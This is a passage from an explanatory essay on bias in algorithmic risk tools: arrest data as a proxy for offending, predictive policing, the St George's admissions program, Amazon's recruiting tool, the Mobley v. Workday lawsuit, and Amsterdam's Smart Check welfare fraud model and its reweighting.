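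Zilka and colleagues estimated how much this matters. They used the arrest histories of 10,000 people in Harris County, Texas, to calculate their scores on four risk tools, not including COMPAS. Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than White people of similar age, the same sex and a similar arrest record. The researchers then used national surveys to estimate how many offences had not led to an arrest, and distributed these among the people in the sample. When they compared Black and White people with similar estimated offending, the gap grew to 4.5 to 11 points.

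The size of the gap is uncertain because these offence histories are partly simulated and national arrest rates may not fit one county in Texas. The reasoning behind the comparison is still sound. If the police make an arrest for one in ten of one person's offences and one in five of another's, and each person has three arrests, the first has probably committed about 30 offences and the second about 15. A tool that gives them the same score looks fair only if we compare their arrests and ignore their offences.

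### Violent offences and a result in the other direction

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by testing risk tools only on arrests for violent crime. Police have less discretion over these arrests, and the racial make-up of those arrested roughly matches victims' descriptions of offenders in surveys. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined whether these arrests are a fair proxy for violent offending.

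They used a national database in which police forces record the incidents they know about, including the offender's apparent race, even when no one is arrested. The sample contained about 3.5 million incidents from 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or White. Black offenders had lower arrest rates than White offenders, the opposite of what we would expect if the police were simply quicker to arrest Black offenders.

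| Share of incidents that led to an arrest | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

Much of the difference comes from geography. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black, compared with 54% and 57% in and around Nashville. Within each city, the police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with White offenders, so its low arrest rate reduced the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan.

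Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible reasons why police forces that deal with more Black offenders make fewer arrests. The police may put less effort into solving the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black. Or residents who distrust the police, sometimes because of past mistreatment, may be less willing to help find a suspect. The database has too little information about cooperation to distinguish between these explanations. Either way, many victims see no arrest, and arrest rates were lowest when both offender and victim were Black.

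The researchers also adjusted for circumstances such as weapons, injuries and whether the victim knew the offender. This left only a small racial difference for assaults, and its direction depended on which incidents they included. A single number for the effect of race would also hide differences by the victim's race and the type of crime. When the victim was White, the police were generally more likely to arrest a White offender than a Black one, but they seemed less likely to do so for rapes and simple assaults of Black victims.

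Suppose two people, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, are equally likely to commit another assault. The one in Memphis is about half as likely to be arrested for it, so a risk tool trained on Tennessee's arrests could learn to rate people like him as safer. Since most offenders in Memphis are Black, the tool could underestimate reoffending in a mostly Black group, contrary to the usual expectation. It could also underestimate the risk from sex offenders, because so few rapes lead to an arrest.

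This is compatible with the Oakland results. Drug arrests usually begin with officers searching for drugs, while assault arrests usually begin with someone calling the police. Heavy patrols can therefore inflate drug arrests in the same neighbourhood where neglect or distrust reduces assault arrests. Lowering every Black defendant's score to make up for biased drug enforcement might make the predictions for assault worse, and Fogliato and colleagues warn against such corrections.

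The study's own data also have gaps. In 2019, victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police, and the database omits the rest. It also counts most Hispanic people as White, and some police forces may leave out incidents that did not lead to an arrest. The study is strong evidence that arrest rates vary greatly by place and offence, but much weaker evidence about racial differences in how often violent offenders avoid arrest.

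### Where these tools stand in 2025 and 2026

Police forces still forecast where crime will happen. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, a British study from August 2026, includes hotspot mapping among its cases, such as a West Midlands Police model of knife crime. It lists feedback loops and the weakness of arrests as a proxy for crime among the risks. In the United States, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* described predictive policing in July 2026 as one of the most debated and misunderstood strategies. American police departments are also adopting AI for other work, such as drafting reports and analysing evidence (Watford, 2026, *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*).

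Risk scores for defendants were common before trial and at sentencing in most American states, according to a 2023 survey by Zilka and colleagues. The scores may affect decisions less than one would expect from the argument over COMPAS. Zilka and colleagues cite a study of Virginia, which found that judges' adoption of a risk tool changed neither the incarceration rate nor the crime rate. The study also found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities in sentencing.

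Newer systems assess drivers. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme, revealed by the Associated Press in 2025, that searches licence plate records for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags cars for officers to stop. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a 404 Media report that Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity. The units pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of a specific crime.

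Such a programme could create the same feedback as a patrol that never visits district B, because officers learn only what is in the cars they search. If the Border Patrol judged its system by the number of successful searches, almost any pattern would seem to work once officers had stopped enough cars that fitted it. To test the flags, the agency would have to compare how often officers find something in flagged cars and in similar unflagged cars.

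## Learning from past decisions: medical school admissions and hiring

An arrest reflects both what a suspect did and what an officer decided, but some labels record only a decision. In a bank's files, "repaid the loan" describes what a borrower did, while "received a loan" describes what a loan officer decided. A model trained to predict who received a loan learns to predict loan officers' decisions, and its accuracy measures how well it imitates them.

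Suppose 100 men and 100 women with identical grades apply to a college, and the selectors interview 50 of the men and 30 of the women. A model trained on these decisions will correctly predict that the selectors would give each man a 50% chance of an interview and each woman a 30% chance. A model that gave everyone 40% would fit decisions held back from training less closely, so a developer who chose the model with the better fit would keep the one that discriminates.

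### The St George's program

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to choose which applicants to interview. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he was one of the assessors who read the application forms and wanted to save time and make the decisions more consistent. The school rejected about three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone and offered places to about 70% of those it interviewed, so the first screening mattered more than the interview.

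Franglen studied how he and his colleagues sorted the forms, wrote rules to sort them the same way, and adjusted the rules until the results matched. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that by 1979 the program's gradings had a 90-95% correlation with the selection panel's. IEEE Spectrum describes this as agreement 90 to 95% of the time, which is a different measure. The school was satisfied with the results, and by 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

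The application form did not ask about race, so the program used surname and place of birth to class people as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". High scores counted against applicants. A non-European name could add 15 points, and being female added three on average. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this in November 1986. Collier (2020) recalls asking an administrator who was processing applications to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, which gave a score of 19. When they changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score rose by 18 points, the sum of the two penalties, to 37. The applicant would have got an interview with the first score but not with the second.

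Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law. In a report published in 1988, the Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school later offered places to three people it had previously rejected.

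No one could have detected this from the program's high agreement with the selectors. If the school had removed the penalties and held the same number of interviews, 60 of the 2,000 applicants (3%) would have gained an interview and 60 others would have lost one, changing 6% of the decisions. A program that agreed with the selectors on 95% of applicants would then have agreed on at least 89%. The fairer program would have looked slightly worse because the test counted the selectors' discriminatory decisions as correct.

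Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program only reproduced existing bias and added none. That seems right about where the penalties came from, but automation changed how they were applied. Human assessors differ, so an applicant might have reached one who didn't care about surnames. After 1982 the program applied the same rule to every applicant, and it would have kept doing so even if all the old assessors had retired.

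Franglen wrote and adjusted the program's rules by hand, so it was not machine learning in the modern sense. A learning algorithm would adjust the rules automatically towards the same target, and penalising non-European names would likewise bring it closer to that target. The main difference is that Franglen had to write the penalty down, while a learned model could spread it over hundreds of small weights on surnames, birthplaces and schools, none of which would look like a rule about race.

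### Amazon's recruiting tool

In October 2018 Reuters published *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on interviews with five people familiar with the project. They said that a team at Amazon had been building software since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The software consisted of 500 models for different jobs and locations, which learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

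Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but they could still have discriminated in other ways. It had disbanded the team by early 2017. Reuters' sources said that the software also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and that recruiters looked at its recommendations but did not rely solely on them. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Some later accounts say the tool produced male-only shortlists, but Reuters did not report this.

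The cause of the bias is disputed. Reuters attributed it to the predominance of men's résumés among those Amazon had received over ten years. The statistician Thomas Lumley (2018) objected that this would not be enough, because a model should estimate the probability of acceptance, which human bias would affect but the overall proportions of men and women wouldn't.

Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the company hires 10% of each group. A model that predicts whether an applicant will be hired gives both groups a 10% chance, even though 90 of the 100 people hired are men. But a model that scores résumés by their resemblance to those of past employees would favour men, because most of its examples are men's résumés. Either prejudiced decisions or a poor choice of method could therefore have led Amazon's models to favour men. Reuters did not report exactly what label the models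 used, so the common claim that the tool copied Amazon's recruiters is a plausible inference.

Lumley thought a respectable organisation should have expected such a problem, whatever its cause, and audited the results. He then revealed that he had been talking about St George's.

### Predicting performance instead

A company could try to avoid copying its recruiters' decisions by training a model on how well employees performed. This helps only if the measure of performance is fair. A manager who undervalues women's work will rate women lower, and a model trained on those ratings will learn the same bias. Sales figures or exam results leave less room for this.

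The larger difficulty is that a company sees only how the people it hired perform, just as the bank never learned whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the company has rarely hired from some group, it has little evidence about that group, and a model trained on its records may never recommend the hires that would provide more evidence. The model's errors can also favour a group that recruiters disliked. If interviewers demanded more of women in ways that nobody wrote down, the women they hired would be unusually able, and the model might overrate other women with similar résumés.

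In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), the economists Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman proposed giving some weight to what a company could learn from choosing an applicant. Their algorithm estimates each applicant's chance of success and adds a bonus that grows with the estimate's uncertainty. An invented example with two colleges shows how this works, with a bonus of one standard error (a common measure of an estimate's uncertainty).

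| | College A | College B |
|---|---|---|
| Past hires | 100 | 4 |
| Hires who did well | 60 | 2 |
| Estimated chance of success | 60% | 50% |
| Bonus for uncertainty | 5 points | 25 points |
| Score | 65% | 75% |

An ordinary model would keep choosing graduates of college A. The exploring algorithm tries college B because its graduates might be much better than four cases suggest. If the company hires eight more of them and half do well, the estimate stays at 50% but the bonus falls to 14 points, so college B's score is 64% and the algorithm returns to college A. If seven of the eight do well, the company has found good employees it would otherwise have missed.

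Li, Raymond and Bergman tested this on applications for professional jobs at a large American company, which interviewed about 5% of applicants and hired about 10% of those it interviewed. They trained their algorithms on applicants from 2016 and 2017, then simulated which applicants from 2018 and early 2019 each algorithm would have chosen for an interview. The label was whether an interviewed applicant received and accepted a job offer.

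About 10% of the applicants chosen by the company's screeners were Black or Hispanic. An ordinary supervised model would have reduced this to about 2%, or 5% if it kept updating on new outcomes. The exploring algorithm would have raised it to about 23%, although nobody had instructed it to favour any group. The researchers estimated that both kinds of algorithm would also have chosen applicants more likely to be hired than those the screeners chose.

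The last result is the hardest to establish, because nobody knows whether the company would have hired the people it never interviewed. Some screeners were more lenient than others, and which screener an applicant got was essentially a matter of chance, so the researchers could study people who got an interview only because their screener was lenient. Among these people, those with high scores from the exploring algorithm were more likely to be hired. This is fairly good evidence about borderline applicants, but weaker evidence about people whom every screener would have turned down.

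The use of job offers as labels also limits what the study can show. For someone screening résumés, an offer is an outcome, because it happens later and depends on the applicant, but it is also the interviewers' decision. Exploration supplies missing labels without correcting any bias in those decisions. If interviewers held Black applicants to a higher standard, the exploring algorithm would select more of them for interviews, observe more rejections, and eventually learn to stop choosing them.

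### Whether a written rule is easier to catch

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argued that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove. A human selector accused of discriminating can offer a plausible reason for almost any choice, and may not know the real one. An investigator can't change the applicant's sex, ask the selector to judge the application again, and expect an honest answer. With an algorithm, the investigator can examine the label, the inputs and the training data, and rerun the model on altered cases.

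Collier did this at St George's. His test took a few minutes and isolated the effect of sex and race for one applicant, which no study of the human selectors could have done. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time and that St George's was caught only because it had put its biases into a program. Figures from the period make this credible. At St George's, 12% of students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this "more worrying than reassuring", because the gap suggested that other schools might be worse. But nobody could confirm that from students' names alone, because the figures didn't show who had applied. The commission therefore recommended adding a question about racial origin to the application form.

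But the rules were just as readable during the four years the school used them. A senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Franglen assured a committee that the rules came from data on past admissions and would have only a marginal effect. In 1984 the administrator William Evans raised the problem internally, and his manager told him to keep it confidential, partly so that Collier wouldn't hear of it. Anyone who examined the program could easily have proved the discrimination, but the school had no independent person whose job was to check, and Collier found it because somebody had left a door open.

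Amazon's engineers could likewise identify the terms their software penalised, which would have been much harder with a recruiter's private impressions. But outsiders learned about the problem three years later from anonymous sources, and they still can't inspect the models. Kleinberg, Ludwig and their co-authors anticipated this difficulty. They wrote that the benefits would depend on laws requiring companies to keep records of how they built their algorithms and to make them available for examination. With that condition, their argument fits both cases well. The same kind of test can also work on language models that rate applicants, if the investigator can run the system an employer uses.

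### *Mobley v. Workday*

An American lawsuit against Workday, a company that sells hiring software, involves a dispute over access to evidence. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and that all of them rejected him, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting. Some of the plaintiffs' rejections, including his, allegedly came within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race.

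The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces. If so, the training data would reflect whom those employers had chosen in the past, and the tools could reproduce past prejudice much as the St George's program did. Workday disputes this, saying that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers control whom they reject. According to HR Dive (2026), the plaintiffs have also alleged that the tools used employment gaps and medical leave as inputs, either of which could act as a proxy for disability.

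Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the plaintiffs argue *disparate impact*, where an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed people over 40 to join a collective action for age discrimination. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says the standard at this stage is low and that the court examines the evidence more closely later. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Lin thought the main question was whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40, and that common evidence could answer it even if employers used the recommendations differently.

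The plaintiffs have since won further procedural rulings. In June 2026 Lin let them pursue nationwide claims under Californian law because they had sufficiently alleged that Workday took part in the misconduct from its headquarters in the state (Miller, 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*). In July the court refused Workday an early appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

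The plaintiffs have had less success getting evidence about the tools. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists a ruling of 1 June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the company does not have to hand it over. According to Workday, the data they did obtain contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. As with the missing race question at British medical schools, the lack of a record of the protected attribute makes any disadvantage to the group harder to measure.

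On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. Two companies built the three features at issue, using different training data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on. Of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had enabled one of these features and nearly 500 had not.

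Workday points out that the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from both kinds of employer. This is a reasonable objection to treating a rejection as proof that the AI was responsible, but it doesn't show that the tools had no effect, because most applications fail anyway. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. A tool could halve one group's chances, and most people in every group would still be rejected. Detecting this would require comparing the groups' success rates among similar applicants whom the tool had scored.

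So far, the plaintiffs have established that a software supplier can be made to defend a claim of this kind, even though employers make the final hiring decisions. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate, or that they learned from employers' past choices. Lin will hear arguments on 9 March 2027 on both of Workday's filings, which concern whether applicants can sue as a group. She could decide that without ruling on how the tools treat applicants.

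## Trying to remove bias from a welfare fraud model in Amsterdam

The city of Amsterdam was building a model called Smart Check to screen welfare applications, and it wanted to show that a city could do this fairly. It had reason to be careful, because a national fraud detection system had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents claiming childcare benefits. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam gave journalists Smart Check's code and documentation, along with several versions of the model.

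*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, explains how the newsroom tested the model. Lighthouse Reports also worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* on a longer account, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, and city staff ran them and sent back the totals. The reporters saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers, although the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

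### What the model predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and sends it to the enforcement department if something looks wrong. Investigators there can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, and the applicant may wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's decision about which applications to send for investigation. It hoped the model would flag fewer people and find more errors, saving €2.4 million a year.

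The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". It gave each application a score and flagged those that scored above 0.56. An enforcement officer then checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second employee investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

The score depended on 15 inputs. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for the model, they covered applicants' addresses and housing, earlier benefits, assets and income. The developers left out nationality and gender, and they tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They dropped age after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates. The city knew that other inputs could still act as proxies, a problem its *Fairness Handbook* (2022) describes.

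Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that calculates how much each input contributes to the score and adds up the contributions. Staff could see, for example, that an applicant's assets had raised the score and by how much, but not why people with such assets had more often been worth investigating in the past.

The labels came from about 3,400 past investigations. They recorded whether city employees had judged a case worth investigating, and the city admitted that this judgement was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also had little evidence about people it had not investigated, just as the bank knew nothing about the applicants it had refused.

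### The first version and the choice of a measure

Before putting the model into use, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

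Lighthouse Reports published rates for the first version that can be converted into numbers of people.

| For every 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Not worth investigating | 530 | 403 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
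| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first two percentages suggest that the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests that it was harder on Dutch applicants, since flags on them were more likely to be mistakes. As with COMPAS, the measures conflict because the groups had different recorded rates of the outcome, here 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones.

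The city chose to equalise the first percentage, which Lighthouse Reports calls the *false positive share*. Officials reasoned that needless investigations do harm, so each group should bear an equal part of that harm. They rejected the last percentage because they thought it mainly measured how efficient the model's predictions were. The false positive share was also easier to calculate, because the city only had to check the people it flagged. The ordinary false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged applicants had done nothing wrong.

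However, two groups can make up equal shares of the wrongly flagged applicants even when members of one group are more likely to be wrongly flagged. Suppose the city had reduced the number of wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137, the same as for Dutch applicants. The model would still have flagged 34% of the 403 non-Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating, compared with 26% of the 530 Dutch ones.

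The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which Pulitzer Center describes as a rare step before introducing such a system. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. This fits poorly with the simple theory that a model copies the prejudices of the people who produced its data.

One possible explanation is that caseworkers needed less evidence to suspect a Dutch applicant. Suppose they send 100 Dutch and 100 foreign applicants for investigation. Because the evidence against the Dutch applicants is weaker, investigators find problems with 47 of them, compared with 60 of the foreign applicants. A model trained on these 200 cases will rate foreign applicants as riskier, even though the caseworkers were quicker to suspect the Dutch ones. Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam, but it fits both sets of results.

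### How reweighting works

The developers knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias. They used *reweighting*, which changes how much each past case counts in training without changing the inputs or labels. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had been worth investigating and to non-Western applicants who had not been, and less weight to everyone else.

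An invented set of 1,000 past cases shows the effect. The weights below make the "investigation-worthy" label equally common in both groups.

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

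During training, the algorithm now counts an error on a case with a weight of 1.25 one and a half times as much as an error on a case with a weight of 0.83. The weights matter when an input is a proxy for nationality. Suppose 80% of non-Western applicants and 20% of Western applicants have had several addresses, and within each group, having several addresses is unrelated to whether an application deserves investigation. Without weights, 56% of the people with several addresses have the label "investigation-worthy", compared with 44% of the others, so the model learns to associate several addresses with that label. With the weights, the figure is 50% for both, so the number of addresses no longer helps the model predict the label.

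To calculate the weights, the city needed to know each past applicant's nationality, even though the model never used it as an input. Using the weights also involves a judgement, because the calculation is the same whatever caused the original difference between the groups. If the difference came from how caseworkers chose whom to investigate, reweighting helps to correct it. If non-Western applicants really did make more errors, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch, reweighting keeps the model from learning a true pattern in order to spread the burden of investigations.

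As the city wanted, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share on the data it had, and largely removed the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city reported in its public Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

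The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, because nobody had tried to correct that. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting made this worse. The city did not notice because its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

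Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned about effects like these. He pointed out that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. A developer could also calculate weights for each of these groups, but 3,400 past cases would soon be too few. Splitting them by only five yes-or-no characteristics and the label gives 64 combinations, averaging 53 cases each.

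### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and a flag could now lead to an investigation. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Both differences were the reverse of those in the first version. The model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children.

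Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations, and that flagged applications were about as likely as before to deserve one. The City of Amsterdam's research platform reports that, in the final evaluation, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The accounts also differ on whether the pilot included a direct comparison. According to Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any comparison had to use caseworkers' results from an earlier period, and the choice of period could affect which method looked better.

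The accounts agree that the city could not rule out discrimination. Its evaluation called the bias analysis inconclusive. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced in November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. In April 2024, the city council agreed to end the project. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

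### Why the bias changed direction

The simplest explanation is chance. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 women and 80 men. A gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex. If it had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the gap would be 195 women to 160 men, and chance would produce one that large less than 4% of the time. A pilot of this size could therefore easily fail to show whether the gap was due to chance, and the city's evaluation left that question open. But the first version of the model had wrongly flagged men more often, so chance would have to account for the whole change between versions, which is larger than either gap.

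The applicants may also have changed. The earlier applications came from a period that included pandemic lockdowns, and people who applied in 2023 may have had different jobs, housing or reasons for needing help. The same input could therefore have meant something different in 2023.

The training data and real life differed in the share of applications that deserved investigation, and this difference almost certainly mattered. Suppose a model flags 70% of the applications that deserve investigation and 25% of those that don't. If half of 1,000 applications deserve it, the model makes 350 correct flags and 125 wrong ones. If only 70 deserve it, the model makes 49 correct flags and about 233 wrong ones. Lighthouse Reports likewise concludes that the threshold was too low for the pilot and that the city could have fixed this by raising it.

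This explains why there were too many flags but not why more of the wrong ones went to Dutch people. If anything, a model with equalised false positive shares should wrongly flag non-Dutch people more often. In the earlier example, equalising those shares left blameless non-Dutch applicants more likely to be flagged than blameless Dutch ones, and most real applicants are blameless.

Inconsistent labels are a more promising explanation. A flag counted as wrong if an employee decided that the application did not deserve investigation. Experts made this decision as an exercise before the pilot, but during the pilot it affected real people. If staff then became more willing to clear Dutch people and women, the model would seem to have become biased against both groups even if it had not changed. This would also explain why the pilot's errors resembled those of the caseworkers, whose suspicions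 other employees also checked. This explanation is only a guess, but the city could have tested it by asking two people to judge the same files independently, with names, nationality and sex removed.

Finally, reweighting removes the link between nationality and the label in past cases, so it can overcorrect if the difference between the groups is smaller among new applicants. That could explain why the bias by nationality reversed, but it less easily explains the reversal for sex, which the city had not tried to correct. Reweighting could have affected women indirectly if an input linked to nationality was also linked to sex. But the gap between men and women had remained after reweighting in the earlier tests, so something else probably changed between those tests and the pilot.

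No single explanation accounts for all the results, and several could be true at once. Running the original, unweighted model on the pilot applications would help distinguish between them. If it also wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often, the applicants or the labels must have changed. If it still wrongly flagged foreigners and men more often, reweighting would be the more likely cause.

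### The case that testing worked

Amsterdam tested its model before using it and again in practice, and stopped when the results were bad. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. That model, built by the consultancy Accenture, used 315 inputs to score about 30,000 welfare recipients, and the city investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores each year. The inputs included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the ranking also took account of people's clothing. Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only marginally better than picking people at random.

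van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that Rotterdam could have identified the bias before using the model, by examining its inputs in the light of how Dutch welfare offices had long treated migrant mothers. That is convincing for a model that takes account of language courses and past partners. It would have been less help in Amsterdam, where the developers had already removed the most suspicious inputs and biases appeared anyway.

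After the city stopped the pilot, the process was still unfair because it went back to relying on caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this hard to accept. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city might not have learned about its caseworkers' bias without testing the model. It has done little with that knowledge so far, and has several times postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

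### The case against automating the task

In March 2022, long before the pilot, the Participation Council advised the city to stop the project because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and scoring everyone to find them was disproportionate. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had supported the project, now says the city won't use AI to evaluate applicants again.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) generalises this view by calling for a ban on *risk profiling* in welfare, policing and migration. Risk profiling here means any assessment of how likely a person or group is to break a rule, and the ban would apply even if a human made the final decision. The report draws on 133 academic publications and more than a decade of Amnesty's own work. Its account of Smart Check relies on the journalists' investigation, so it adds no new evidence about Amsterdam.

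It argues that welfare fraud is harder to label than credit card fraud. A bank that suspects credit card fraud can phone the customer and ask about the payment. Welfare fraud depends on whether somebody meant to deceive, which may take years and a court case to establish, so authorities use mistakes in applications as a proxy. Amsterdam avoided part of this problem by predicting which applications deserved investigation rather than which applicants were dishonest, but that made the label depend even more on the judgement of city staff.

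Amnesty also objects to prediction without theory, drawing on Mel Andrews and colleagues, who criticised the studies of faces. If developers never state why an input should be related to fraud, nobody can check the reason or know when the prediction will fail. Smart Check's inputs, for example, included the number of addresses on file for an applicant. People who move often may make mistakes because their housing is unstable, or they may be hiding a partner's income. Help with the form would suit the first case, and an investigation the second. The correlation could also weaken for different reasons, for example if the city simplified the form. The developers could see exactly how much each input added to a score, but without a theory they had little to help them explain why the errors changed direction.

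The report overstates this argument by saying that officials should assume a correlation is spurious unless they have rigorously ruled that out. A correlation can be useful for deciding whom to check even if nobody knows its cause, as long as it lasts and the checks do little harm. Amnesty's case is stronger where the checks are intrusive, as they are here. Amnesty also claims that no AI could ever do this task. A failed pilot and Rotterdam's poor results make that plausible but can't prove it.

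Much of the report's criticism applies to caseworkers too, since they pick out people who resemble past offenders. Amnesty suggests choosing people for checks at random, which would spread the burden evenly across groups without any weights. But if 3% of applications are fraudulent, about 97 of every 100 random checks would fall on honest applicants. A city could accept that if the checks were brief and polite, but not if they involved searching people's homes. De Zwart questioned the choice of task, asking why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied for it.

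### What European law asks of training data

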